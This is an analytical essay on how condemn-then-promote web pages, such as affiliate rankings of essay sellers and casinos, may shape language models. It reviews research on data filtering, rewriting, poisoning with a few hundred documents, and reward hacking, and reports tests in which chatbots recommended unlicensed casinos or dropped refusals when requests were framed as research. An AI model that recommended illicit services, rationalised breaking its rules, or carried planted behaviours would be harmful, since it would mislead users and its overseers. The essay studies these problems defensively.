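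Disapproval also differs from a purpose because a sincere condemnation normally leads a reader to expect the conduct less, while an inoculation instruction leads a reader to expect it more. How much less depends on the corpus. In the invented corpus of 1,000 pages, a list of sellers followed 64% of condemnations, so by the loss formula the push would be 0.36. With only 6 condemning affiliates among the 600, the figure was 2% and the push would be 0.98. Each condemn-and-promote page might therefore change a model more when such pages are rare. The title or an earlier phrase will often make the list predictable, though, and then the push is small whether such pages are rare or common.

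Once pages that condemn sellers and then rank them are common, the condemnation could begin to work like an inoculation. It would predict a ranking, so the model might learn to rank sellers only after condemning them. This is the "disclaimer, then list" lesson, and it would make the chatbot's own warning a cue for the recommendation.

Some evidence suggests that an instruction can trigger the behaviour it forbids. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions answered as Hitler would have answered them, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples, all under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The models almost never gave their name as Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did with the training instruction. They also did so at substantial rates after "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which forbids the behaviour in similar words.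 Results varied widely between training runs, and a different training instruction caused far fewer problems, so the researchers present these results as examples of what can happen.

Tan and colleagues found something similar with a milder subject. A model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time instead of about 10%. Adding an instruction about either loving owls or hating owls during the second model's training prevented this increase, but adding one about loving birds did not. They suspect that the word "owl" made the difference, whatever the attitude towards it. If condemnations work the same way, naming a service on a page may matter more than disapproving of it. But a reader could not notice any attitude in lists of numbers, so they are only loosely comparable to a web page.

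The research-only statement on essay sellers' websites resembles the educational framing more than a moral warning does, because it gives the sale a respectable purpose. A model trained on those sites might learn that supplying an essay is fine when the customer wants it for research, and then be more willing to help anyone who mentions research. But the sites also let customers specify a grade, which casts doubt on the stated purpose, whereas nothing in Betley and colleagues' examples cast doubt on the teacher's reason.

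It probably also matters whether the framing and the conduct are in the same text. The educational requests and the inoculation instructions appeared directly beside the conduct they explained. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jose and Stastny that instead used separate documents to present reward hacking as acceptable. Those documents did not prevent emergent misalignment once the model learned to hack. The two approaches differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a page combining condemnation with promotion could have a different effect from the same sentences on separate pages. It does not show what that effect would be, because all of these framings excused or requested the conduct, while an affiliate's warning condemns it.

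### A filter that disregards the writer's opinion

Developers who write their own training documents can decide how to treat text that reports bad conduct and disapproves of it. In November 2026, Khursheed and colleagues published a study of character training, which teaches a model to behave consistently with a constitution. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 13,000 to 14,300 machine-written documents for each of three constitutions. All three had rules against causing serious harm and gaming an evaluation.

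Another model first checked each document and rejected any in which ChatGPT, the documents' name for the model, actually breaks one of its rules, even if the writer calls this a failure or a case of misalignment. Documents could still describe hypothetical violations or say what ChatGPT should avoid. They could also criticise ChatGPT, because the checker was told to judge ChatGPT's conduct and not the writer's opinion of it.

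By the same standard, an affiliate page would fail because of its ranking, however firmly its author condemned cheating. The rule fits the evidence from Hu and colleagues that descriptions of a model's misconduct can make the misconduct more common. But Khursheed and colleagues adopted the rule as a design choice when preparing their data. Their experiments compare constitutions and kinds of later training, so they don't establish that the rejected documents would have done harm. A direct test would be to train a second model with those documents included and compare its conduct with the first model's.

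The rule might also be too strict for web pages. It would exclude a company's honest report of its chatbot's failure, even though that report may contain the clearest explanation of why the behaviour was wrong. Losing such reports matters little when a developer can generate thousands of replacements with a model, but it matters more when the reports come from the web.

Khursheed and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward some of their models for breaking a rule they had learned, by answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, their rate was nearly as high as the original model's. A model whose constitution had never contained the rule against harm resisted the training about as well, so the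 rule itself does not explain the delay.

The rule did affect the justifications in the models' written reasoning. The character-trained models' reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because the weapon was only a small one, before 92% of their harmful answers. The figure for the original model was 34%. The character-trained models had learned the stated norm from documents and the contrary conduct from rewards, and their reasoning still cited the norm when their answers broke it. This is some evidence for the earlier suggestion that post-training could explain a chatbot that warns and then recommends.

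## Pretraining experiments that remove, add or rewrite harmful text

Researchers who set stated claims against examples mostly started with an existing model, but models are usually trained on web pages during pretraining. Studying that stage requires pretraining several models from scratch on text that differs in one chosen way. Few researchers can afford the computing time, which was about 20,000 chip-hours on high-end AI chips for each model that Tice and colleagues trained.

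Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on pages that condemn a harm while promoting it. Researchers have instead removed, added or rewritten hateful forum posts and text about medicine, dangerous biology and misbehaving AI systems. How their results apply to the Quillmoor page depends on which of these it most resembles.

### Good examples and bad examples

Tice and colleagues tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, and varied only the material about AI. One model was trained on the text as it was. For another, the researchers used a keyword filter to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents, and replaced it with repeats of other text. The remaining two were trained on the unfiltered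 text plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AI systems that misbehaved, for instance by deceiving their developers, and the other's described AI systems that behaved well in similar situations.

A chatbot wrote the test's 4,174 questions from articles, podcasts and textbooks on AI safety. Each question puts the model in a difficult position and offers a good action and a bad one that has an obvious attraction, such as avoiding shutdown. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated matching documents, on average about 2,800 of each kind per question. They generated none for the other 1,503, so they could use those to test whether what the model learned carries over to new situations.

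| Material about AI | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing the existing discussion, and the benefit carried over to the held-out questions. Adding bad examples raised the rate of misbehaviour by six points on the matched questions but did not raise it on the held-out ones. Each question had two options, so a model choosing at random would score 50%, and even the model with added bad examples showed no real preference for misbehaviour. The effect of filtering is harder to interpret because the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI along with the unfavourable.

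All four models then received the same post-training. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. Ordinary post-training therefore did not remove the difference that pretraining had made. In some comparisons, it made the model with good examples slightly worse. Tice and colleagues blame a mismatch: the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, while their questions concerned deception and power-seeking. A developer whose safety training does not cover essay sellers might likewise fail to correct what a model learned about them from the web.

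Many of the good documents describe an AI system that considers a bad act and rejects it. For example, it might think about hiding a mistake from its developers, work out why that would be wrong, and then report the mistake. Its conduct matches the norm stated in the document. The Quillmoor page also includes the moral objection, but it then ranks the sellers.

The bad documents are more like that page, because they show an AI system taking the bad action and explain why it didn't take the good one. But that explanation need not condemn the bad action. Some of these systems presumably lied about their intentions, but the researchers did not compare documents about deceitful systems with documents about openly disobedient ones. Their results therefore support adding text in which words and conduct agree, but don't show how much harm text does when the two conflict.

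The test also measures judgement more than conduct, because the model only picks between two written options. Tice and colleagues acknowledge their questions are simplistic, and they could do only one training run for each condition.

### Why some exposure can help

Removing text about AI improved the model in that experiment, but removing harmful text can make a model harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models, with about a billion parameters, on mixtures of ordinary web text and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for hateful language. Each mixture contained the same amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web text, and enough 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. The researchers trained two models on each mixture.

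More forum text made the untreated models more toxic, up to a point. But when the researchers tried several ways of reducing toxicity, these worked better on models that had trained on some forum text. The table gives average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' responses to one set of prompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
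| Instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The forum text helped most when combined with steering, which pushes a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text as the model writes. However, strong steering also made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. With training on example answers, the most familiar form of post-training, the forum text improved the score by less than two points. The benefit of exposure therefore depends heavily on what the developer does after pretraining.

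Li and colleagues think the forum text gave the models a more distinct concept of toxicity. A model represents more concepts than its internal space has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts have to overlap. The researchers measure this overlap, which they call entanglement, as follows:

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j

Each v is a vector of length 1. A value of 0 means the concept overlaps with no other, and a value of 1 means it lies along the same line as another. In a toy model with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added more examples of it. So if toxicity is rare in a model's training data, pushing the model away from it will also disturb harmless concepts that lie in nearly the same direction.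 In the larger models, a simple classifier detected toxicity from the internal activity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, when the training text included the forum.

This supports keeping condemn-and-promote pages only if they would give a model a distinct concept of insincere promotion. That concept seems harder to learn than abuse, because a paid ranking can read just like an honest one. The developer would also have to use the concept in later training. Developers routinely train chatbots not to be abusive, but it is less clear that they train them not to condemn a service and then rank its sellers. Without such training, the relevant row of the table is the one for no treatment, where the model trained with forum text was more toxic.

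### Rewriting harmful pages

A developer can also keep the information on a harmful page but change how it is presented. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3. In one example, the original page is little more than the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching. In the rewritten version, a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it is painful. For pages that scored 4 or 5, they generated conversations in which someone politely refuses a harmful request and gives reasons. They then turned these conversations into "moral education" articles on the ethics of the subject.

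The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of this text and gave them standard post-training. After this, the models they compared refused nearly all harmful requests. They then trained the models on school mathematics problems, which were unrelated to safety but made the models refuse fewer harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics training |
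|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral education added as well | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest pages did worst. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn how to respond to harmful patterns it has never encountered. But they also warn that training only on safe pages risks losing a good deal of factual knowledge, which could make a model worse in other ways. The five-point difference between this model and the one trained on unchanged web text is therefore weak evidence for their explanation.

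They describe moral education as bringing the largest gain, although in their own figures it adds 5.1 points and the refusals add 8.5. The order of the steps may also matter, since each addition had less left to improve than the one before. The refusals closely resemble the behaviour in the test, whereas the moral education articles had to affect it less directly, so a gain of five points from the articles seems quite impressive.

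Maini and colleagues reduced the rate further, to about 8%, by inserting a special marker throughout harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model wrote an answer, a program looked one step ahead and discarded the drafts most likely to lead to the marker. Adding the marker only in post-training left the rate at about 30%. A developer could mark condemn-and-promote pages the same way instead of rewriting them, but would first have to find them.

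The rewriting instructions would need changes for these pages. Maini and colleagues told their model to put explicit disclaimers before sensitive ideas and to make every sentence safe when read on its own. The Quillmoor page already comes close to meeting both requirements. It opens by calling the practice cheating, and no single sentence in it is alarming. "Never missed a deadline in our tests", for example, could describe an ordinary business. The harm comes from the sentences in combination. A rewriter following the original instructions might return the page almost unchanged, or expand the disclaimer and keep the ranking.

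It would be better to instruct the rewriter to explain what the author is doing. The rewrite might say that some websites tell students that buying essays is cheating and then rank the sellers, because the sellers pay the websites for each customer. This would state the incentive, as a line disclosing a commission does, and give the model evidence that similar rankings are unreliable. But it would work only if the rewriter identified the conflict, and promotional claims usually survived the paraphrasing that Graf and colleagues tested.

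### Which lessons can a filter remove?

Filtering has worked best against specific factual knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats and pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, but the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

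The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as well as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. Training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models. A post-training safeguard mostly suppresses knowledge that a model still has, whereas a filtered model has to learn the facts from scratch.

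This seems to contradict the finding that models trained only on safe pages were more willing to answer harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because one kind of experiment concerns knowledge and the other concerns propensities, or general tendencies in behaviour, such as toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes it. A model needs no precise facts to show a propensity, since it can be rude using ordinary words or attempt to answer a dangerous question without knowing the answer. This explanation is speculative but fits the results. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from Maini and colleagues and found that filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones.

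The names and reputations of essay sellers are more like knowledge. Nobody can work out from general principles that Quillmoor exists or is supposedly punctual. If the claim about punctuality appears only on affiliate pages and in the seller's advertising, a good filter could keep a model from learning it. The name might still appear in news reports and students' complaints, which would do less harm and could even help a model warn people.

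The norms are more like propensities. A model can learn to rank things from millions of harmless pages about kettles and hotels, and apply the same habit to essay sellers. Even a perfect filter for pages that condemn a harm while promoting it would leave that ability intact. The habit of giving a disclaimer and then a list falls somewhere in between. It doesn't depend on exact facts, but it may come from a fairly narrow set of pages, so a filter might weaken it.

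A chatbot also doesn't need to remember a name if it can look it up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a biology question, the models used it well. A chatbot with web search could take Quillmoor's name from a page published yesterday, whatever its developer had filtered out of the training data, so its norms would matter more than its memory.

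### Cutting the list and keeping the warning

A page that condemns a harm while promoting it contains some sentences that a developer might want to keep. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a way to remove parts of a document. They wanted to stop models from learning medicine but still let them learn related subjects such as biology. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides, and the researchers then applied either loss masking or removal to the medical tokens. Loss masking keeps the tokens in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces each token with a blank marker, so the model never processes the original word.

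The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, removing tokens had the same effect on medical text as cutting training compute by a factor of more than 7,000, while removing whole documents had the same effect as cutting it by a factor of about 30. Removing tokens also did less damage to the models' ability in biology for the same loss of medical ability, because the researchers did not have to discard a whole article over one medical paragraph.

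According to the loss formula, the method would do what a developer wants on the Quillmoor page. In the invented corpus of 1,000 pages, 540 affiliates followed their condemnation with a list and 300 sincere authors did not. If the developer masks every list, none of the 540 counts towards the loss, and nothing in training pushes the model to expect a list after a condemnation. If the classifier misses one list in ten, 54 lists remain against 300 sincere warnings, and the probability of a list is 54/354, or about 15%, down from the original 64%.

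But removing 90% of the affiliate pages outright would give the same 15%. Partial removal keeps only a short warning from the Quillmoor page, and universities publish better ones. The method makes more sense for pages with two authors, like the American university pages where essay sellers inserted passages with links. Cutting those passages would leave the university's advice in the training data. Partial removal would also limit the damage from mistakes, since a false alarm on a students' union guide might remove one paragraph instead of the whole guide.

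On pages with a single author, partial removal makes an insincere warning look sincere. The model loses evidence that some people who condemn essay sellers also earn money from them, so it has less chance to learn what such authors are like. Loss masking might preserve some of that evidence. If the list stays visible as context and only the commission line counts towards the loss, the model could learn that such lists go with commissions without being trained to write the lists. This is conjecture, and masking was less effective than removal in the medical experiments.

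When Rathi and Radford added errors to their labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, but that also removes more useful text. Medical words are fairly easy to recognise, but promotion is harder to label because a phrase like "best for tight budgets" can be promotion on one page and harmless on another. Classifiers that learned from labels for entire sentences or documents were only slightly worse at picking out tokens, so a developer might not need people to mark every phrase.

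Rathi and Radford also tested whether filtered models could learn to refuse health questions. After being trained to do so, the model filtered by removing medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary requests. The model filtered by removing whole documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

The researchers suspect that the first model learned a simple rule, to refuse when the words were unfamiliar. They don't expect this rule to work for toxicity, because a filtered model will still have encountered most of the words in harmless settings. The same problem applies to promotion, because a filtered model might not know "Quillmoor" but would know "deadline", "essay" and "best overall". They still think their results probably extend to filtering for a model's character, but they have not tested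 that.

### Timing and quantity

Developers who add or rewrite text also have to decide when the model should train on it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education from Maini and colleagues and varied only when training on them began. Three models trained only on safe pages for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens before the other material was added. A fourth trained only on safe pages throughout.

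With ordinary text generation, the models that started on the new material after 20% or 60% of pretraining answered the fewest harmful requests. Before post-training, the model trained only on safe pages answered the most of the four. After further training on mathematics, the model that started at 20% did best. But when the researchers used the harm marker to discard risky drafts, starting from the beginning worked best, perhaps because the model needs long practice to connect the marker with harm. The models that started earlier also trained on more of the new material, which complicates the comparison. Sam and colleagues point out that more of it did not always make a model safer, so quantity alone cannot explain the results. Their study shares its data and several authors with the study by Maini and colleagues, so the two are not independent evidence against training on safe pages alone.

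In one version of their experiment, Tice and colleagues started even later, adding their documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training. After post-training, that model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that got the good examples throughout. The late version used only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, and a developer could try it on an existing model without paying for a new pretraining run.

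Late text can also do harm. Adding bad examples late in pretraining caused lasting harm in the experiments, while spreading them throughout pretraining did not leave the post-trained model worse than the unfiltered one. Developers often save their best-quality text for the end of pretraining. If a condemn-and-promote page gets into that final portion, it could have more influence than it would have had earlier. A developer who can carefully check only part of the corpus should probably check that part.

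It is also unclear how many pages it takes to have an effect. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on text of which 0.1% promoted an unwanted behaviour. Three of the four behaviours tested, including a preference for one product over its rival, were still measurable after post-training. The fourth, compliance with harmful requests, was not. For the simplest behaviour, producing gibberish, 0.001% of the text was enough.

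The surviving product preference is the most relevant result, since affiliates also want a model to favour a particular seller. Graf and colleagues found that most of a similar preference disappeared after further training as an assistant. The form of the text may explain the difference, because the promotional material in the study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues looked like conversations with a chatbot, and affiliate pages do not. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, a 0.1% share is a billion tokens, or a million pages of 1,000 tokens each. A 0.001% share is 10,000 pages, which a determined group of spammers could produce, though filters would remove most of them.

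Some effects may require even less text than these shares suggest. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple behaviour in models of very different sizes, however much other text the models trained on. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one such behaviour. The behaviours depended on an artificial cue that appeared in no ordinary document, so nothing else in the corpus contradicted the poisoned documents. The same could be true of a seller's name, which few other pages may mention. A norm about cheating is different because university websites and student handbooks also address cheating.

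### Four remedies compared

The experiments suggest four ways a developer could handle pages that condemn a harm while promoting it. The table lists the main drawback of each and the assumption that most needs testing.

| Remedy | Closest evidence | Main cost | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole page | O'Brien and colleagues | Sincere warnings lost by mistake, and fewer examples for later training to use | A harm filter can find most of these pages despite their disclaimers |
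| Remove only the promotional passages | Rathi and Radford | Accurate labels for short passages, and insincere warnings that now look sincere | A method that works on medical knowledge also works on a willingness to recommend |
| Rewrite the page with context | Maini and colleagues | A language model has to process every page the filter flags | The rewriter notices the conflict and doesn't keep the praise |
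| Add text whose words and conduct agree | Tice and colleagues | Generating the text, and a small loss of general ability | Examples about AI systems in dramatic situations carry over to everyday requests |

Removing whole pages is the best way to keep sellers' names and reputations out of the training data. It sacrifices little useful information, since a model could learn most of what these pages contain better elsewhere, but it does little to change a model's willingness to rank sellers. Partial removal is worth the extra effort mainly where a seller has altered someone else's page. Rewriting is the only one of the four methods that could teach a model why the original author wrote as they did, although no one has tried it on text whose authors hide a motive behind a disclaimer.

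Adding text has the strongest support as a way to shape the norms themselves. The improvement from 45% to 9% was large and extended to new situations, and a clear difference remained after post-training. Adding text is also the only remedy that doesn't require the developer to find the harmful pages first, which matters because a disclaimer may help those pages get past a filter. Tice and colleagues combined their filter with the good examples and got about the same result as with the good examples alone.

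Scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. But the model that got the documents throughout pretraining scored 11 points lower than the unfiltered model on each of two reasoning tests. The models that got them late lost less on those two tests. Each condition was run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

For essay sellers, a suitable document might describe a student who asks an assistant for a reliable service the night before a deadline. The assistant considers naming one, explains why it won't, and helps the student write to the tutor for an extension. The document should not mention a real seller, because even a thousand stories about an assistant that refuses to recommend Quillmoor would still teach a model that Quillmoor sells essays. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents full of deliberately false biology, hoping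 to obscure the true facts, but these often raised their filtered models' scores on the subject they wanted to suppress.

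## Observations of deployed chatbots asked for harmful services

Reporters and researchers have asked deployed chatbots for illegal or unlicensed services and recorded the answers. People use these products, unlike the small models in most of the pretraining experiments. But nobody outside the companies knows what text the chatbots were trained on, or exactly how post-training changed them. Most of the tests concern gambling, where anyone can look up a casino's licence in a public register.

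### Seven chatbots in ten countries

In *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*, an investigation for the news organisation Investigate Europe, Peigné and Portocarrero (2026) spent two weeks testing ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Grok, Meta AI and the French chatbot Le Chat in ten European countries. They wrote in the national language and asked, among other things, which casinos had the biggest bonuses and which didn't require proof of age. In about three quarters of the replies, the chatbots recommended gambling sites with no licence in Europe. Regulators had already blacklisted or fined dozens of these sites.

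That figure combines different kinds of requests. If licensed casinos must check customers' ages, a chatbot asked for a casino that doesn't can only recommend an unlicensed one or decline. Plainer requests are more informative. When the reporters in Greece asked only for good bonuses and fast payouts, ChatGPT recommended ten casinos with "remarkable features", all of them on the Greek regulator's blacklist. Copilot also recommended unlicensed casinos in Austria in response to a plain request. Peigné and Portocarrero don't break their total down by prompt, so it isn't clear how often plain requests led to such recommendations.

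The chatbots behaved quite differently. Some prompts asked for gambling sites that skip identity checks or operate outside self-exclusion schemes, which let people with a gambling problem block their own access to every licensed site in a country. In response, Grok, Meta AI and Gemini recommended unlicensed operators in all ten countries, and one Meta AI reply called casinos with no identity checks the "Holy Grail!". Claude was the most likely to avoid naming any unlicensed operators. But when the reporters asked for the top ten sites outside the British scheme, all seven chatbots recommended sites that might get around it.

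Copilot's answer in France most resembles the Quillmoor page. It listed ten casinos without identity checks, but declined to "encourage their use" and cited the risk of fraud and the lack of protection for players. ChatGPT gave a weaker warning beside a British list. It condemned nothing and told players to do their own safety checks before joining, which left the responsibility with the customer, as the Italian streamer's notice did.

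Microsoft told the reporters that Copilot draws on various websites and encourages users to review its sources, and that automated systems and human reviewers help prevent harmful recommendations. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behaviour, and that ChatGPT had done so in this case, offering factual information and lawful alternatives. That seems to contradict the reply listing ten blacklisted casinos in Greece, unless OpenAI was referring to a different reply.

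In a joint investigation, the Guardian put six prompts about unlicensed casinos to five chatbots in the UK. According to eWEEK's *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds* (2026), the testers could get all five to recommend illegal operators. Some chatbots compared bonuses or advised on avoiding anti-money-laundering checks, and Meta AI called checks on a player's wealth "a bit of a buzzkill". Only Copilot and ChatGPT opened any answers with a health warning, and only two of the five mentioned support for addiction. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Promote Illegal Gambling and Advise on Bypassing Safeguards* is an incident-register entry with an AI-written summary of the same story, so it adds no further evidence.

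If chatbots had generally learned from the web to put a disclaimer before a list, warnings at the top of answers should be common. Three of the five chatbots never opened with a health warning. They may have warned about something else, or further down, but if most chatbots shared the habit, it would probably be more evident in these results.

### A study from the affiliate trade

Keurmerk Verantwoorde Affiliates (KVA), which published a Dutch study of AI assistants in September 2026, is a quality mark for gambling affiliates (van der Beek, 2026, *Ai‑aanbieders verspreiden valse informatie over illegale goksites*). XY Legal Solutions, the firm that set up the KVA (FocusGN, *Study warns unlicensed gambling operators share personal data*), ran the tests in August and September (Evans, 2026, *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed casinos as KSA-approved*). The KVA has a stake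 in the subject, because the websites that carry its mark presumably lose business when a chatbot sends a player to an unlicensed casino. That is a reason to read the study carefully, but the researchers checked every operator against the Dutch regulator's public register, and anyone could repeat that check.

For *Onderzoek KVA* (2026), CasinoNieuws.nl put three series of three questions to each of ten chat and search tools: the seven from the European test, Perplexity, DeepSeek and Google's AI Mode. The first series was neutral. It began with a question about the best online casinos in the Netherlands, followed by a request for a top 50 and a question about which international gambling sites are popular there. The second series steered the tool towards sites outside the national self-exclusion register. The third presented the questions as research into illegal gambling.

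The first series is less neutral than its label implies. If fewer than fifty casinos hold a Dutch licence, no tool can give an accurate top 50 of licensed ones. The question about popular international sites has a similar problem, because a truthful list could well include illegal operators. Peigné and Portocarrero cite an estimate by Yield Sec, a market-intelligence firm, that illegal operators took 71% of online gambling revenue in the EU in 2024.

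*Dutch Study Finds AI Chatbots Present Unlicensed Casinos As KSA-Approved* (Walsh, 2026) reports that all ten chatbots tested named at least one unlicensed operator, four of them after a single question. Eight did so in the neutral or leading series. In the research series, Grok, Copilot, Claude, Meta AI and Gemini declined the first two questions but named operators on the third. Those five clearly had some rule against naming such sites, but stopped following it within one short conversation. ChatGPT named unlicensed operators in all three series.

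Copilot also produced a list of fifty "legal" casinos that included unlicensed ones, and wrongly stated that all of them were connected to the self-exclusion register. Gemini and Le Chat gave similar false assurances. This failure differs from condemning a service and recommending it anyway, because a chatbot that calls an unlicensed casino legal may have a good norm, to recommend only licensed casinos, and be wrong about the licence. An advertisement that falsely claims a licence is a likelier source of that mistake than a page that condemns a service while promoting it, since the writer of such a page admits that something is wrong with the service. The KVA wants AI companies to check the official register before describing a casino as legal, which would correct the factual error but would do nothing about refusals that fail on the third question.

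The KVA describes its sample as indicative and notes that answers change with model updates, settings and timing. Walsh lists the tools and their errors but not the web pages the tools cited, which would have been the best clue to where the names came from.

Walsh's own article, published on Gambling.com, ends by directing readers to the site's recommended casinos. It warns about one group of casinos and promotes another, which the site vets against each country's regulator, so it isn't a condemn-and-promote page. But a model that learned only the order of topics would still learn that links to casinos follow warnings about them.

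### Election betting in Texas

In October 2026, two Princeton researchers tested what chatbots say about a law and what they do when a user is about to break it (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026, *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*). They used the free versions of five chatbots, from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and xAI. Betting on an election is a misdemeanour in Texas. In one session, the researchers asked whether such betting was legal there. In a fresh session, they posed as someone in Austin who wanted to bet $100 on the state's Senate race, and asked for the odds and where to place the bet. They ran this pair of sessions ten times with each chatbot, with memory turned off, and coded the answers by hand.

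| What the chatbot did | Runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Mentioned the Texas ban when asked about the law | 50 |
| Directed the bettor to a prediction market | 48 |
| Presented that market as a lawful place to bet | 37 |
| Mentioned the ban when asked where to bet | Fewer than 25 |

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Two federal appeals courts have taken different positions on whether federal law exempts these markets from state gambling bans. The chatbots usually mentioned this dispute when asked about the law. A chatbot that treats the exemption as valid can therefore state the ban and recommend a market without contradicting itself. Prem and Kshirsagar consider the exemption unproven and think that, under the ordinary legal position, the Texas ban holds until a court rules otherwise.

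The chatbots' failure to mention the ban is harder to defend, because all of them could describe it. In more than half of the runs, they left it out when a Texan asked where to bet. When the researchers then asked about restrictions, the chatbots raised the legal dispute but generally kept endorsing the markets they had just linked to. This doesn't look like "disclaimer, then list" either, since an affiliate who follows that formula gives the disclaimer without being asked.

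The two markets that kept appearing have announced partnerships to supply data to Google, Perplexity and xAI products. This might explain some of the links, but probably not all. Only two of fifty runs failed to direct the user to a market, so even the OpenAI and Anthropic models must have done so at least eight times out of ten.

The test measures a gap between stated norm and conduct but doesn't trace it to pretraining data, and the gambling testers didn't attempt that either. Khursheed and colleagues could explain the gap in their models because they had created it by teaching a rule through documents and then rewarding answers that broke it. Outsiders testing a commercial chatbot have no comparable record of its training.

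### Requests on X and in shops

Patane came across Grok's recommendations while examining automated accounts that advertised a nudify service on X. Users replied to pictures of women, some of which Grok had generated at other people's request, and asked which app had made the image or which was best at it. Grok named services and linked to them. Patane gives examples but doesn't report how often this happened, and could not tell whether the users wanted such a tool or were trying to get Grok to advertise one.

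In one exchange, a British government account had announced laws against these services, and a user asked Grok which websites the laws might affect. If Grok replied with a list of names, it would inform readers about the law but also show potential customers where to find the services. The condemnation and the list would have different authors, as on the hacked university pages.

Chatbots can recommend risky sites to shoppers who haven't asked for anything dubious. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands. Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. The sites included copies of real shops and sellers of knockoffs. In the answers that showed a risky site, the chatbots recommended it 57% of the time,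 made no comment 34% of the time and warned against it 9% of the time. Presumably they usually mistook the sites for real shops, in which case the recommendations came from bad information and had little to do with the chatbots' norms.

### Has the training data taught chatbots to sell?

Paulo Dimas, who heads Portugal's Center for Responsible AI, blames training data for the gambling recommendations. He told Peigné and Portocarrero that illegal operators publish billions of promotional pages online to capture search results. Dimas said models take in so much of this material that "they learn the marketing language of illegal gambling as a primary dialect".

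The article cites no count to support "billions", and the number looks high. Mendu and colleagues estimated that 0.8% of pages in Common Crawl promote illegal activities of any kind. At that rate, the 245 billion web pages that Reflection AI started with, before deduplication, would include about two billion such pages. The two figures come from different samples, and it is unclear whether Mendu and colleagues would have counted a page promoting an unlicensed casino. Still, the total matters less than the proportion among pages about gambling. If affiliates wrote most of the pages that compare casinos, a model could learn their style for that subject even if those pages are a tiny part of the corpus.

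Some of the replies sound like affiliate marketing. The chatbots described casinos as "perfect for competitive players" and "great for novice gamblers", much as the Quillmoor page matches essay sellers to different students. But pretraining is only one possible cause of this wording. A chatbot that had just fetched an affiliate's list from the web could repeat the list's phrases without having trained on such a page.

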